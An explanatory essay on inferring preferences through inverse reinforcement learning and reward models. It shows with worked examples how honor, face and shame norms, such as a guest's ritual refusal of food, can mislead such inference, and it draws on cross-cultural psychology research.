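# Inferring preferences from behavior shaped by honor, shame and face

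## How machines infer what people want

Preference inference uses what people choose, say or rate to estimate what they want. AI developers rely on it because hardly anyone can write down in advance everything they want a machine to do. The estimate can go wrong in ordinary circumstances. If a host offers food to a hungry friend and she says "No, thank you," an observer who sees only this exchange will conclude that she does not want to eat. The host, who grew up with the same manners, offers again, and she eats.

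Her "no" was a ritual refusal. Etiquette requires such a refusal, and both sides expect another offer to follow. *We Politely Insist* (2025), which tests language models on the Persian politeness code of taarof, draws on scholarship describing Iranian hosts who offer food several times and take the early refusals as good manners. In China, the offer itself may be the ritual. CARLA, a language research center at the University of Minnesota, describes hosts who say "please stay for dinner" to end a visit, in which case the guest should decline and go home. The same polite "no" can therefore come from a guest who is waiting for a second offer or one who intends to leave.

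### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to calculate what people want from how they behave. Ordinary reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Given the reward function, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work. IRL reverses the process by starting with demonstrations, which are records of the states a person was in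 and the actions she took, and searching for a reward function that would explain them.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have long done something similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. One group used Danish car owners' behavior under very high car taxes to estimate their preferences, then computed what the owners would do under lower taxes. Inferring what people want is more attractive than copying their habits because a correct reward function still applies in circumstances the data never covered.

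To get from behavior to reward, the observer must assume something about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that they always pick the best action, but people slip, so many IRL methods use the Boltzmann model:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

One model assumes that a person in state s chooses among the actions open to her with probability P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and everything she can expect afterwards. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action.

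Suppose a driver can go home by the coast road or the highway, and β is 1. If the coast road is worth one unit more to her, she takes it 73 percent of the time; if it is worth two units more, 88 percent. An observer who sees her take the coast road on 73 evenings out of 100 works backward to estimate that she values it one unit more. The Bayesian version of this inference starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function r and updates it on the choices: P(r | choices) ∝ P(choices | r) · P(r).

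### Reward models

Developers of language models use demonstrations too, but mostly for imitation. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the current practice as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce expert answers. Developers also collect comparisons. A rater, someone whom the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score.

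The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73 percent, the same curve as for the driver. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each pick's probability across the dataset. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses, which optimizes it for the raters' habits of judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are not ground truth. Raters make them under instructions, in a cultural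 context and often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

The two methods are no longer clearly distinct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun, 2025) reviews language model alignment as a form of IRL. Wiliński and colleagues applied IRL directly, using 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adult and child users. They fitted a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from a small model's own answers by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and used the classifier's score as the reward. When ties were excluded, an AI judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 85.8 percent of comparisons, against 79.0 percent for fine-tuning alone.

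### A choice as a report of value

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the two methods have much in common by treating each kind of feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. A rater comparing two responses has two options, while a person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from every course of action she could have taken. When there are only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann rule by the numerator gives the Bradley–Terry model, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. The scheme also covers someone pushing a robot's arm away or switching the robot off, and it covers the guest, since she could have said yes.

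Both formulas treat a choice as evidence of value, subject to random error. In the economists' derivation of the same rule, each option's value receives a random shock that the analyst cannot see, and the shocks favor no option in particular. But good manners consistently lead a guest who wants food to refuse the first offer, so an observer who watches more first offers becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion that the guest doesn't want it.

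The formula seems able to explain her refusal if the observer describes her options correctly, as eating at once or eating after a decent interval. Q includes what happens later, so she loses little by declining if a second offer is coming. But the observer has to know about the second offer, and Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that options nobody wrote down are easy to get wrong, which makes the inferences worse. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behavior alone.

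### Norms, sanctions and audiences

The missing element in the guest's case is a social norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not it is law. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) counts rules about how close to stand to someone during a conversation and how loudly to talk as norms. A sanction is the approval or disapproval that others show in response to a person's conduct. Disapproval ranges from a look, through criticism and gossip, to physical violence; *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* focuses on ostracism, gossip and direct confrontation. The audience is the people a person believes will learn of her choice and judge it. If the guest thinks the host's mother can hear her from the kitchen, the mother is part of the audience even if she has gone out.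 Honor, face and shame all concern what a person may lose before such an audience, or in her own eyes.

Little of this shows up in a record of choices. People gossip when the target is out of the room, and someone who obeys the norm gives them nothing to gossip about, so if the threat of sanctions works perfectly, there are none to observe. A shared habit may also involve no norm at all. *Social Norms* (2011), another entry in the same encyclopedia, points out that people brush their teeth every morning without caring whether others do. It also recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. An IRL system that observed only their movements could easily infer a preference for solitude.

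### Three errors that can follow

Misreading such a choice can lead to a wrong prediction in a new setting. An observer who has seen a guest respond only to first offers of food may predict those responses perfectly and still be wrong about how the guest responds to a second offer, or what the guest eats when alone. Even a correct model of how people choose leaves some of this risk, because several reward functions can fit the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard models this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. They cannot guarantee this for a new environment.

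A system can also predict someone's behavior well and still serve her badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that accurately predicts the next cigarette may still miss what this person values. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans modeled the case of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last day. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only for random error was very confident that she did not care about the paper. A model that allowed for procrastination never became confident of that. Neither case involves other people's disapproval, but the same error can arise when disapproval matters. An assistant that correctly predicts the guest's "no" and clears the table leaves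 her hungry because it has mistaken a steady pressure to refuse for a lack of desire.

The remaining error is to treat a group's rule as an individual's taste. Suppose the host's assistant notes that this guest likes to be asked twice. The note is harmless in this house, where the host will ask twice anyway, but it is wrong about her. Asking twice is the custom of her circle, and she may find it tiresome. The assistant would still apply the note in a country where hosts ask once and mean it, and it would have no such note for her neighbor, who keeps the same custom. Reward models run a similar risk on a larger scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry assumes a single reward function behind all the comparisons. If raters prefer a modest, deferential answer because people around them expect modesty, that preference enters the score in the same way as a preference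 for a correct answer.

### The human counterpart

People make a similar inference about each other. Psychologists call it the correspondence bias, which *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines as drawing conclusions about someone's lasting dispositions from behavior that the situation can entirely explain. In the classic demonstration, from 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen the side freely and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Readers of the assigned essays still thought that the writer leaned toward the essay's position, though much less strongly than readers of the freely chosen ones.

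Whether this counts as a mistake is open to dispute. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that situations seldom force anyone completely, so a constrained act should still shift an observer's opinion somewhat. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while a stern attendant looks on. If a is the probability of donating, s the pressure of the situation and d the visitor's disposition, their model is

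log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

A generous visitor with d = 1 donates 73 percent of the time when nobody is watching and 92 percent of the time when the attendant is, so s is 1.5. By the same formula, a stingy visitor with d = −1 donates 27 percent of the time unwatched and 62 percent watched. An unwatched donation is therefore stronger evidence of generosity, since a generous visitor is about 2.7 times as likely as a stingy one to make it, compared with only 1.5 times for a watched donation.

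This is the Boltzmann curve again, with a separate term for the situation that the standard forms of IRL and reward modeling leave out. Walker and colleagues' argument seems sound, and under it the observer can learn something from the guest's refusal if he knows how strong the pressure was. If nearly every guest in that house turns down the first offer, hungry or not, her refusal is almost no evidence about her appetite.

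## Honor, face and shame, and how far culture predicts a person's motives

A hungry guest may hesitate to accept food for several reasons. She may fear that the host will think her greedy, dislike owing him a meal, or feel that accepting too quickly is beneath her, no matter who is watching. To predict what she will do once the host leaves the room, an observer must tell these motives apart, and writers on honor, face and shame have drawn some of the distinctions he needs. Some researchers have also classified whole countries by the motives they expect to find there, so an observer may be tempted to infer the guest's motive from her country of origin.

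### Honor

In *The Pursuit of Honor*, Cross and Üskül (2022) quote a widely cited 1965 definition by Julian Pitt-Rivers, an anthropologist who studied a small village in Spain. He defined honor as a person's worth in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. His encyclopedia entry, *Honor*, explains how the two are connected. A man feels that he deserves respect and claims it through his behavior, and other people then grant or withhold it. If they withhold it, he feels shame. Nobody can humiliate him by denying him respect he doesn't claim, so if he prefers to go last, pushing ahead of him does not humiliate him.

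Honor therefore differs from a clear conscience, which needs no witnesses, although moral philosophers have often equated the two. It also differs from virtue. Pitt-Rivers observed that ridicule destroys people's reputations because they are pretentious, foolish or unlucky, not because they are wicked, and that no moral argument saves a coward's honor. At the other extreme, Thomas Hobbes thought honor was only a matter of winning precedence over others. Pitt-Rivers thought that both Hobbes and the moral philosophers had mistaken one side of honor for the whole.

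Honor can make people turn down things they want. Cross and Üskül cite a traditional Arabic saying, "Honor before bread." In Pitt-Rivers's account, a favor humiliates the person who receives it unless he can return it, so a man who cannot repay a meal has a reason to refuse it even when he is hungry. Obedience also diminishes honor, so he may reject a sensible instruction because of who gave it.

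### Face

Hsien-chin Hu published the standard early study of face in 1944, the first in social science according to *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior* (1980). Hu distinguished two Chinese words that both translate as "face." *Mianzi* is prestige that a person earns by getting on in life, and Hu thought Americans prized it too. *Lian* is a person's standing as someone of decent character. A merchant whose business fails through bad luck may lose mianzi and keep lian, but if he cheated his creditors he loses lian as well. The National Maritime Foundation's *The Chinese Concepts of "Face" by Hsien Chin Hu* quotes Hu's description of lian as both a social sanction that enforces moral standards and an internalized one. A person may therefore follow a norm to protect her lian even when nobody could find out if she broke it.

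Ho's *On the Concept of Face* argues that nobody has to strive for more face, but that losing it is serious and can make it harder to function in society. People lose face when they fail to meet the essential requirements of their position, and they can also lose it through a close relative's failure. If Ho is right, much of the effect of face on behavior will be in what people avoid doing.

The sociologist Erving Goffman turned face into a general concept in his 1955 essay "On Face-Work," later reprinted in *Interaction Ritual*. According to Psych Safety's *On Face-Work*, he defined face as the positive social value a person effectively claims through the line others assume she has taken in an encounter. Her line is the view of the situation and of herself that she expresses through her words and acts. In Goffman's account, face depends on how each encounter unfolds, so she can have it at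 dinner and lose it at a meeting the next morning. Lian and mianzi carry over more from one occasion to the next. *Reconstructing the concept of face in cultural sociology* (2017) points out that Goffman credited the Chinese idea, but in a footnote that few readers notice.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided face into two kinds in their book *Politeness*. Positive face is the desire for others to approve of us and value what we value. Negative face is the desire for others to leave us free to act. An offer of food threatens a guest's negative face by putting her under an obligation, while a flat refusal threatens the host's positive face by suggesting that his food or company is unwelcome. If she declines softly and he asks again, she can accept without seeming to have imposed on him, and he can show that he meant the offer.

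### Dignity and the three cultural logics

Dignity is worth that every person has equally, whatever others think. Unlike honor and face, it does not change with insults or praise. Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, treat dignity, honor and face as three cultural logics, which are sets of shared beliefs, values and practices organized around a central theme. Here, the theme is the source of a person's worth. The table gives the main contrasts described by Cross and Üskül and other psychologists.

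| | Dignity | Honor | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confers worth | Nobody; each person has it from the start | The person and others together, since others must recognize the claim | Mostly others, according to how well the person fills a role |
| How people lose it | Hardly at all | Easily, by leaving an insult unanswered, breaking the moral code or having a relative who does | By failing in their obligations or disturbing harmony in the group |
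| What protects it | Acting on one's own standards and leaving wrongs to the law | Repaying both favors and insults, and guarding the family's name | Modesty, self-restraint and avoiding open conflict, with punishment left to superiors or the group |

Researchers who followed Leung and Cohen usually explain honor by ecology. Thieves can steal a herd in a night, so where law enforcement is far away, a herder's best protection is a reputation for retaliating. Cross and Üskül trace the honor code of the American South to Scottish settlers who had lived under these conditions.

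The same act brings different penalties under each cultural logic. Maitner, DeCoster and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Emotional Functionality*, describe an earlier study in which people judged someone who used force against a person who had taken an unfair share. Participants in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States thought worse of the person who used force than of witnesses who did nothing, while participants in Pakistan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates judged them about the same. A man in Stockholm who refrains from using force may therefore be avoiding disapproval he would not have met in Dubai.

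Maitner and colleagues' own experiments fit the scheme less well. They showed people in eleven countries simple animations in which one figure took resources from another, and asked what the victim should feel and do. The researchers expected participants in honor cultures to link shame with confronting the thief, and participants in face cultures to link it with withdrawing. But in both kinds of culture, participants who expected the victim to feel more shame wanted more aggressive retaliation. These were opinions about an animated victim, but they count against the rule that concern for face always restrains retaliation.

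### Shame, guilt and the fear of being valued less

Guilt and shame often occur together, and the clearest way to separate them is to ask what would happen if nobody ever found out. *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) proposes that guilt guards against harming people one values, which is just as bad if they never learn of it. Shame, on this theory, guards against devaluation, meaning that others come to care less about one's welfare. In the paper's example, someone who would feel both emotions might stay faithful to a partner, whereas someone who would feel only shame might have an affair and hide it. An observer who sees no affair cannot tell the two people apart.

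If shame works as a defense against being devalued by others, it should be strongest where the devaluation would be worst. Sznycer and colleagues tested this with 29 short scenarios, such as neglecting one's children, being stingy, having poor table manners and not knowing how to load a gun. One group of participants rated, from 1 to 7, how negatively they would view someone else in each scenario. A separate group rated how much shame they would feel in that person's place. The participants were 118 Americans and 155 Indians recruited online, and 165 people at an Israeli university, who saw only 24 of the scenarios.

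The researchers then averaged the ratings for each scenario and correlated the two sets of averages:

| | Devaluation by Americans | Devaluation by Indians | Devaluation by Israelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame among Americans | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Shame among Indians | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Shame among Israelis | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Shame followed foreign disapproval about as closely as disapproval at home, partly because Sznycer and colleagues had chosen situations they expected people everywhere to condemn. When they wrote new scenarios on which Indians and Americans disagreed, shame no longer tracked the foreign audience's disapproval. In a second study, with 200 Americans and 151 Indians, devaluation correlated with shame at 0.79 and 0.82, but with anxiety at only 0.37 and 0.57, and with sadness at 0.23 and 0.36. The link with shame therefore isn't just due to unpleasant situations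 producing unpleasant feelings.

These correlations describe scenarios and say little about individuals. Participants' average shame ratings were very reliable, at 0.97 in the American sample, but that figure belongs to the average of 59 people. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of a single person's ratings:

0.97 / (59 − 58 × 0.97) ≈ 0.35

Roughly a third of the variation in individual ratings came from the scenarios, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise. An observer could use the averages to estimate which acts a group finds shameful, but would often be wrong about how much shame a particular member feels.

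Many psychologists hold the rival view that shame depends on how people judge themselves. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, calls such accounts attributional theories. Under these theories, a student who wants to be good at her subject but fails an exam feels guilt if she blames the failure on not having studied, and shame if she concludes that she is unintelligent. Proponents have written that people "focus on others' evaluations because they are feeling shame, not vice versa."

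Sznycer rejects it, but he led the 2016 test and so is not neutral. That test makes it hard to believe that shame has nothing to do with other people's opinions. But it does not rule out self-evaluation, because people who grow up together share standards. An American who thinks badly of neglectful parents will also think badly of herself if she neglects her children, so the two sets of ratings would match even if she never wondered what others thought. Better evidence that other people's opinions affect shame comes from earlier experiments, cited by Sznycer and colleagues, in which criticism or publicity increased people's shame. Both processes probably operate. An observer would see the difference in private behavior, because fear of devaluation should fade once discovery is impossible, while self-reproach may not.

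### People and their cultures

Suppose the observer knows only that the guest comes from a country that psychologists call an honor culture. Leung and Cohen warned against inferring a person's motives from that label. Their Culture × Person × Situation approach treats all three as necessary. Culture determines what a situation means, for example whether a favor creates a debt. People differ in how far they endorse or reject their culture's ideals. An event, such as an insult or a gift, makes those ideals relevant.

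The same personal trait can have opposite effects in different cultures. Leung and Cohen ran two experiments with participants from honor, face and dignity backgrounds, focusing on views about honor-related violence and about whether a person's worth is inalienable or comes from others. The type of person who was most helpful and honest in one culture was the type least likely to be so in another. Suppose approving of retaliation makes people 20 percentage points more likely to return a favor in one group and 20 points less likely in another group of equal size. An analyst who pooled the groups would conclude that approving of retaliation makes no difference, and one who knew only each group's average would miss that members of the same group differ.

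Leung and Cohen drew all their groups from within the United States, so nationality could not have distinguished one group from another. The 1980 paper on Chinese face behavior had criticized a similar reliance on broad categories, in which two scholars generalized from students and officials they had met to the people of Hong Kong, and then to the Chinese as a whole.

### Measuring the logics

Early studies mostly assumed that a sample from, say, Turkey followed the logic of honor, but later researchers began to measure whether it did. Yao and colleagues (2017) asked MBA students in the United States to rate how common certain views were in their own culture. The statements they rated concerned dignity ("People should be true to themselves regardless of what others think"), face ("People should be very humble to maintain good relationships") and honor ("People should not allow others to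 insult their family"). Their answers differed by world region roughly as theory predicted.

A similar questionnaire in eight nations was less successful. Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2020) report in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute of Individuals...?* that respondents in the supposed honor and face cultures rated the honor statements much the same as the face statements. These respondents may simply have tended to agree with whatever they read, a habit more common in some countries than in others.

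Smith and colleagues therefore built a shorter measure and corrected for that habit. They asked 5,064 students, in 29 samples from 24 nations, how well three statements described the people around them: that these people are true to themselves, that they defend their family's reputation, and that they take great care not to embarrass others. They scored each answer relative to the student's other two. By their count, 22 of the 29 samples scored highest on the logic they had expected from earlier literature.

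That literature is inconsistent, however. Maitner and colleagues list the countries that various researchers have classified as honor cultures, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Pakistan and Russia. Honor was not the top score in any of Smith and colleagues' nine samples from those six countries. Yet it was the top score for students in Beijing, supposedly a face culture, and for students in Iowa. The Iowa students' honor score was 0.24, slightly above the 0.20 in South Carolina, although the theory places honor in the American South and dignity in the upper Midwest. These scores show how much a country's label can depend on the questionnaire, but they don't refute the labels, because a single statement about family reputation cannot capture everything that Pitt-Rivers meant by honor, and students are not typical citizens.

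Smith and colleagues then asked whether the scores also predicted other things, such as how students saw themselves, how they had handled a recent quarrel, and how freely people around them changed friends and groups. They separated individual-level effects, found by comparing students within the same sample, from sample-level effects, found by comparing whole samples. An individual-level comparison might be between a student who sees a strong concern with face around her and a classmate who sees little.

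| Logic | Predictions tested | Supported at the individual level | Supported at the sample level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Honor | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Face | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The counts include a few results that fell just short of statistical significance. Smith and colleagues suggest that dignity works more through individuals and face more through the surrounding society. This fits the theory, but the support is weak because the individual and societal counts differ by only one result for dignity and two for face.

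They found that within samples, students who saw more concern with honor around them cared slightly more about what others thought of them, but across samples, students in places with more concern for honor cared less on average. Assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among their members is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, and here it would get the direction of the relation wrong.

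### What people value and what they think others value

The questionnaires by Yao and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues ask what other people think. Someone may accurately report that her neighbors prize modesty without prizing it herself. In *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor"?*, Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) measured personal and perceived views separately. Participants said how much they agreed with each statement about honor, face or dignity, and then how much they thought most people in their society would agree. The researchers surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies around the Mediterranean, in East Asia and in the English-speaking West. A follow-up on honor surveyed 5,471 adults in 14 societies.

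The regions differed more in what participants thought others valued than in what they valued themselves. Japanese and Korean students saw face values as more widespread in their societies than students elsewhere did, but did not hold those values unusually strongly themselves. Students in Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt held them most strongly. Greek and Greek Cypriot students thought honor was fairly important to their compatriots but rated it low for themselves. This hints at pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm while believing that most others accept it, but the scores can't confirm it because they only rank regions against one another.

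In a survey by Vignoles and colleagues, Spain and Italy seemed no more concerned with honor than Britain and the United States, although Pitt-Rivers had founded the study of honor on his work in a Spanish village. Pitt-Rivers had also described separate codes for the sexes, with precedence for men and sexual purity for women. The survey found almost no difference between men and women, except that young women, more than young men, thought their societies cared about sexual propriety. These findings may differ from his because society has changed since the 1960s, or because an ethnographer can notice things that a survey misses.

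Vignoles and colleagues next tested whether honor explained four psychological tendencies that earlier research had linked to Mediterranean societies. Perceived norms explained two of them. In samples where people thought honor mattered more to others, participants reported more emotions such as pride and anger, relative to emotions such as closeness to others, and more often remembered events as if watching themselves from outside. Perceived norms did not explain the closer link between happiness and the first kind of emotion, or the habit of drawing oneself larger than one's friends. Personal honor values explained none of the four tendencies.

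This result is easy to overstate. Samples with stronger personal honor values also reported more pride and anger and more memories from outside. Personal values did not explain the difference because the Mediterranean samples as a whole did not hold them more strongly than the others. The analysis also rests on 22 groups, each the men or women of one society. For memory, the Mediterranean samples did not differ reliably from the rest once the researchers added up every path in their model, so there was little overall difference to explain. The study measured feelings and memories, so it cannot establish that people choose according to the norms they perceive.

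Values also explained very little of the variation in pride and anger among individuals within a sample. Perceived honor values, together with age and social status, explained 0.3 percent of it, and personal values, together with the same two factors, explained 3.1 percent.

### Nationality as a prior

A Bayesian observer should sometimes let a person's nationality shape the prior. Students in Turkey, Lebanon and Egypt held honor values more strongly than students elsewhere, and also saw those values all around them. But Smith and colleagues cite research showing that values vary far more between individuals than between nations. If a tenth of the variation lies between countries, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by only about 5 percent.

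Nationality is more useful as evidence about the pressure on a person. Walker and colleagues' model of the donation jar has separate terms for the situation and the visitor's disposition, and what a guest believes her compatriots expect belongs with the situation. Suppose a guest has a 50 percent chance of being hungry, and guests who aren't hungry refuse a first offer 95 percent of the time. If she follows a custom of ritual refusal and also refuses 90 percent of the time when hungry, her "no" lowers the probability that she is hungry only from 50 to 49 percent. If she follows no such custom and refuses only 10 percent of the time when hungry, the same "no" lowers it to 10 percent. Her nationality changes how the observer should interpret the refusal but doesn't change the initial 50 percent estimate.

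Even there, knowing her nationality is of limited help. An observer who gives even odds that she follows the custom would put the chance that she is hungry at 34 percent. If her nationality raises the odds that she follows it to 70 percent, his estimate rises to 41 percent. He still doesn't know whether to clear the table, and he would learn more from making a second offer than he did from her nationality.

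The available averages also describe a narrow set of people. Vignoles and colleagues kept only student participants who had been born in the country, had lived there for at least half their lives and belonged to its ethnic majority. This makes comparisons between societies cleaner, but it also makes the figures least reliable for migrants, their children and members of minorities, whose private values may come from one place and their audiences from another.

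## How the threat of disapproval misleads inverse reinforcement learning

The model of the donation jar kept a visitor's generosity apart from the pressure of the attendant's stare. Inverse reinforcement learning can make the same separation if the observer splits the value of an act in two. Let u(a) be the private value of act a, meaning how much a person values the outcome apart from how others will judge her for it. Let c(a, m) be the sanction cost, the loss she expects from other people's disapproval if she does a before audience m. Before that audience the act is worth

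V(a, m) = u(a) − c(a, m)

to her, and the Boltzmann model becomes

P(a | m) ∝ exp(β · [u(a) − c(a, m)])

The disapproval in c comes from other people. Guilt she would feel with nobody watching does not belong in c, because it does not depend on m.

Standard IRL does not include m. An observer who records only what was on the table and what she did will assign each act a single value, and the value that fits her behavior is u − c. Observing more dinners at the same table cannot separate u from c, because her choices depend only on the difference between them.

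### The guest's refusal in numbers

Suppose that eating is worth u = 2 to the guest, that accepting at the first offer costs her c = 3, and that declining is worth 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let this host ask only once. With β = 1,

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 3))) = 0.27

The observer calculates the log-odds from the 27 percent, log(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, and concludes that eating is worth −1 to her and that she mildly dislikes the food. He therefore predicts that she will also eat with probability 0.27 when she is alone with the same dish. The true probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

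After 100 dinners the standard error of his estimate is about 0.23, and after 10,000 it is about 0.02, but both estimates center on −1. Many different guests would have produced the same record:

| Private value u | Sanction cost c | Accepts in company | Eats when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

IRL without an audience variable always picks the top row.

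### Comparing company with solitude

An observer who sees her in both settings can do better. Her log-odds of eating are β · u = 2 when she is alone and β · (u − c) = −1 in company. Subtracting the second from the first gives β · c = 3, so c = 3 if β = 1. If he doesn't know β, he can still divide β · c by β · u to learn that c is one and a half times u.

Researchers in IRL use a similar method against a different ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the classic result that behavior in one environment reveals a reward function only up to a "potential." The potential assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state s, and γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the person discounts the next step. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on where she started, so they never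 change what she chooses. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ambiguity is resolved by demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, which are the rules for which state follows which action.

Changing the audience fits this scheme if the observer treats disapproval as a consequence of the guest's action. When the host is present, accepting food leads to a state in which he thinks the guest greedy, but when she is alone it does not. The dynamics change while the worth of the food and the pain of being thought greedy stay fixed, so the two settings give two equations for the two unknowns. The choice of settings matters more than their number. An observer who has seen the guest with one host learns a great deal from seeing her alone for an evening, but nothing more from seeing her with a second host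 who has the same manners. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

The subtraction assumes that u and β are the same in both settings and that the private setting carries no sanction. Each of these assumptions can fail in ordinary life.

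Company can change what the food is worth to her. Suppose the other guests leave the dish untouched and she takes this as a sign that it is poor, so u is only 1 at the table, while the sanction is 2. She still accepts 27 percent of the time, and when she is alone on another evening, with no one's example to follow, she still eats 88 percent of the time. The observer calculates c = 3, but one unit of that comes from what she inferred about the dish. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) found that people's own preferences and what they learned from others jointly influenced decisions in every condition of its experiments. It also warns that people tend to surround themselves with others who share their preferences, which makes the two influences harder to separate. The observer can also underestimate the sanction. If good company raises the value of the meal to 3 and the sanction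 is 4, the observer again calculates 3, which is too low.

She may still be judged for what she eats alone, because the host may count the slices in the morning. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he will notice, and the sanction for being found out is 3, the expected sanction is 1. She then eats with probability 0.73, and the observer concludes that u = 1 and c = 2. Both estimates are too low by 1, the sanction she expects even when alone. Guilt would distort the estimates in the same way.

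The host's presence may change β. If it flusters her and β falls to 0.5, she accepts 38 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes β = 1 throughout calculates c = 2.5. If it makes her more deliberate and β rises to 2, she accepts 12 percent of the time and he calculates c = 4. He can check whether β changes by observing a choice that nobody judges. If she takes coffee over tea 73 percent of the time alone but only 62 percent in company, her β has halved, provided that coffee carries no social meaning in that house.

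### Why behavior alone cannot separate a planner from its reward

The comparison also assumes that the guest tends to choose what is worth more to her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can learn without that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including all her biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy she follows, then p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, and ask which pairs (p, R) are consistent with π.

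Any reward function fits the observed policy π if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces π whatever reward it receives. An assistant that optimizes one of these reward functions cannot rule out losing at least half of what it could lose in the worst case.

Suppose that the guest always declines in company and always eats when alone. (The proofs use policies without randomness.) Each row of this table explains her behavior perfectly:

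| Her planner | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Weighs the food against the disapproval | She likes the food and dislikes disapproval |
| Follows a fixed rule whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each setting, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each setting, 0 for anything else |
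| Does the reverse of what the first planner would do with the same reward | She hates the food and enjoys disapproval |

The table already includes her behavior in private, so observing the evening she spent alone has not helped resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity can remain after observation in any number of environments, unlike the one about potentials.

Simplicity does not single out the first row, even though the others may look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. The second, third and fourth rows are close to the shortest explanations possible, because a few extra instructions turn the policy into any of them. The last row is about as long as the first, because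 it only adds two minus signs.

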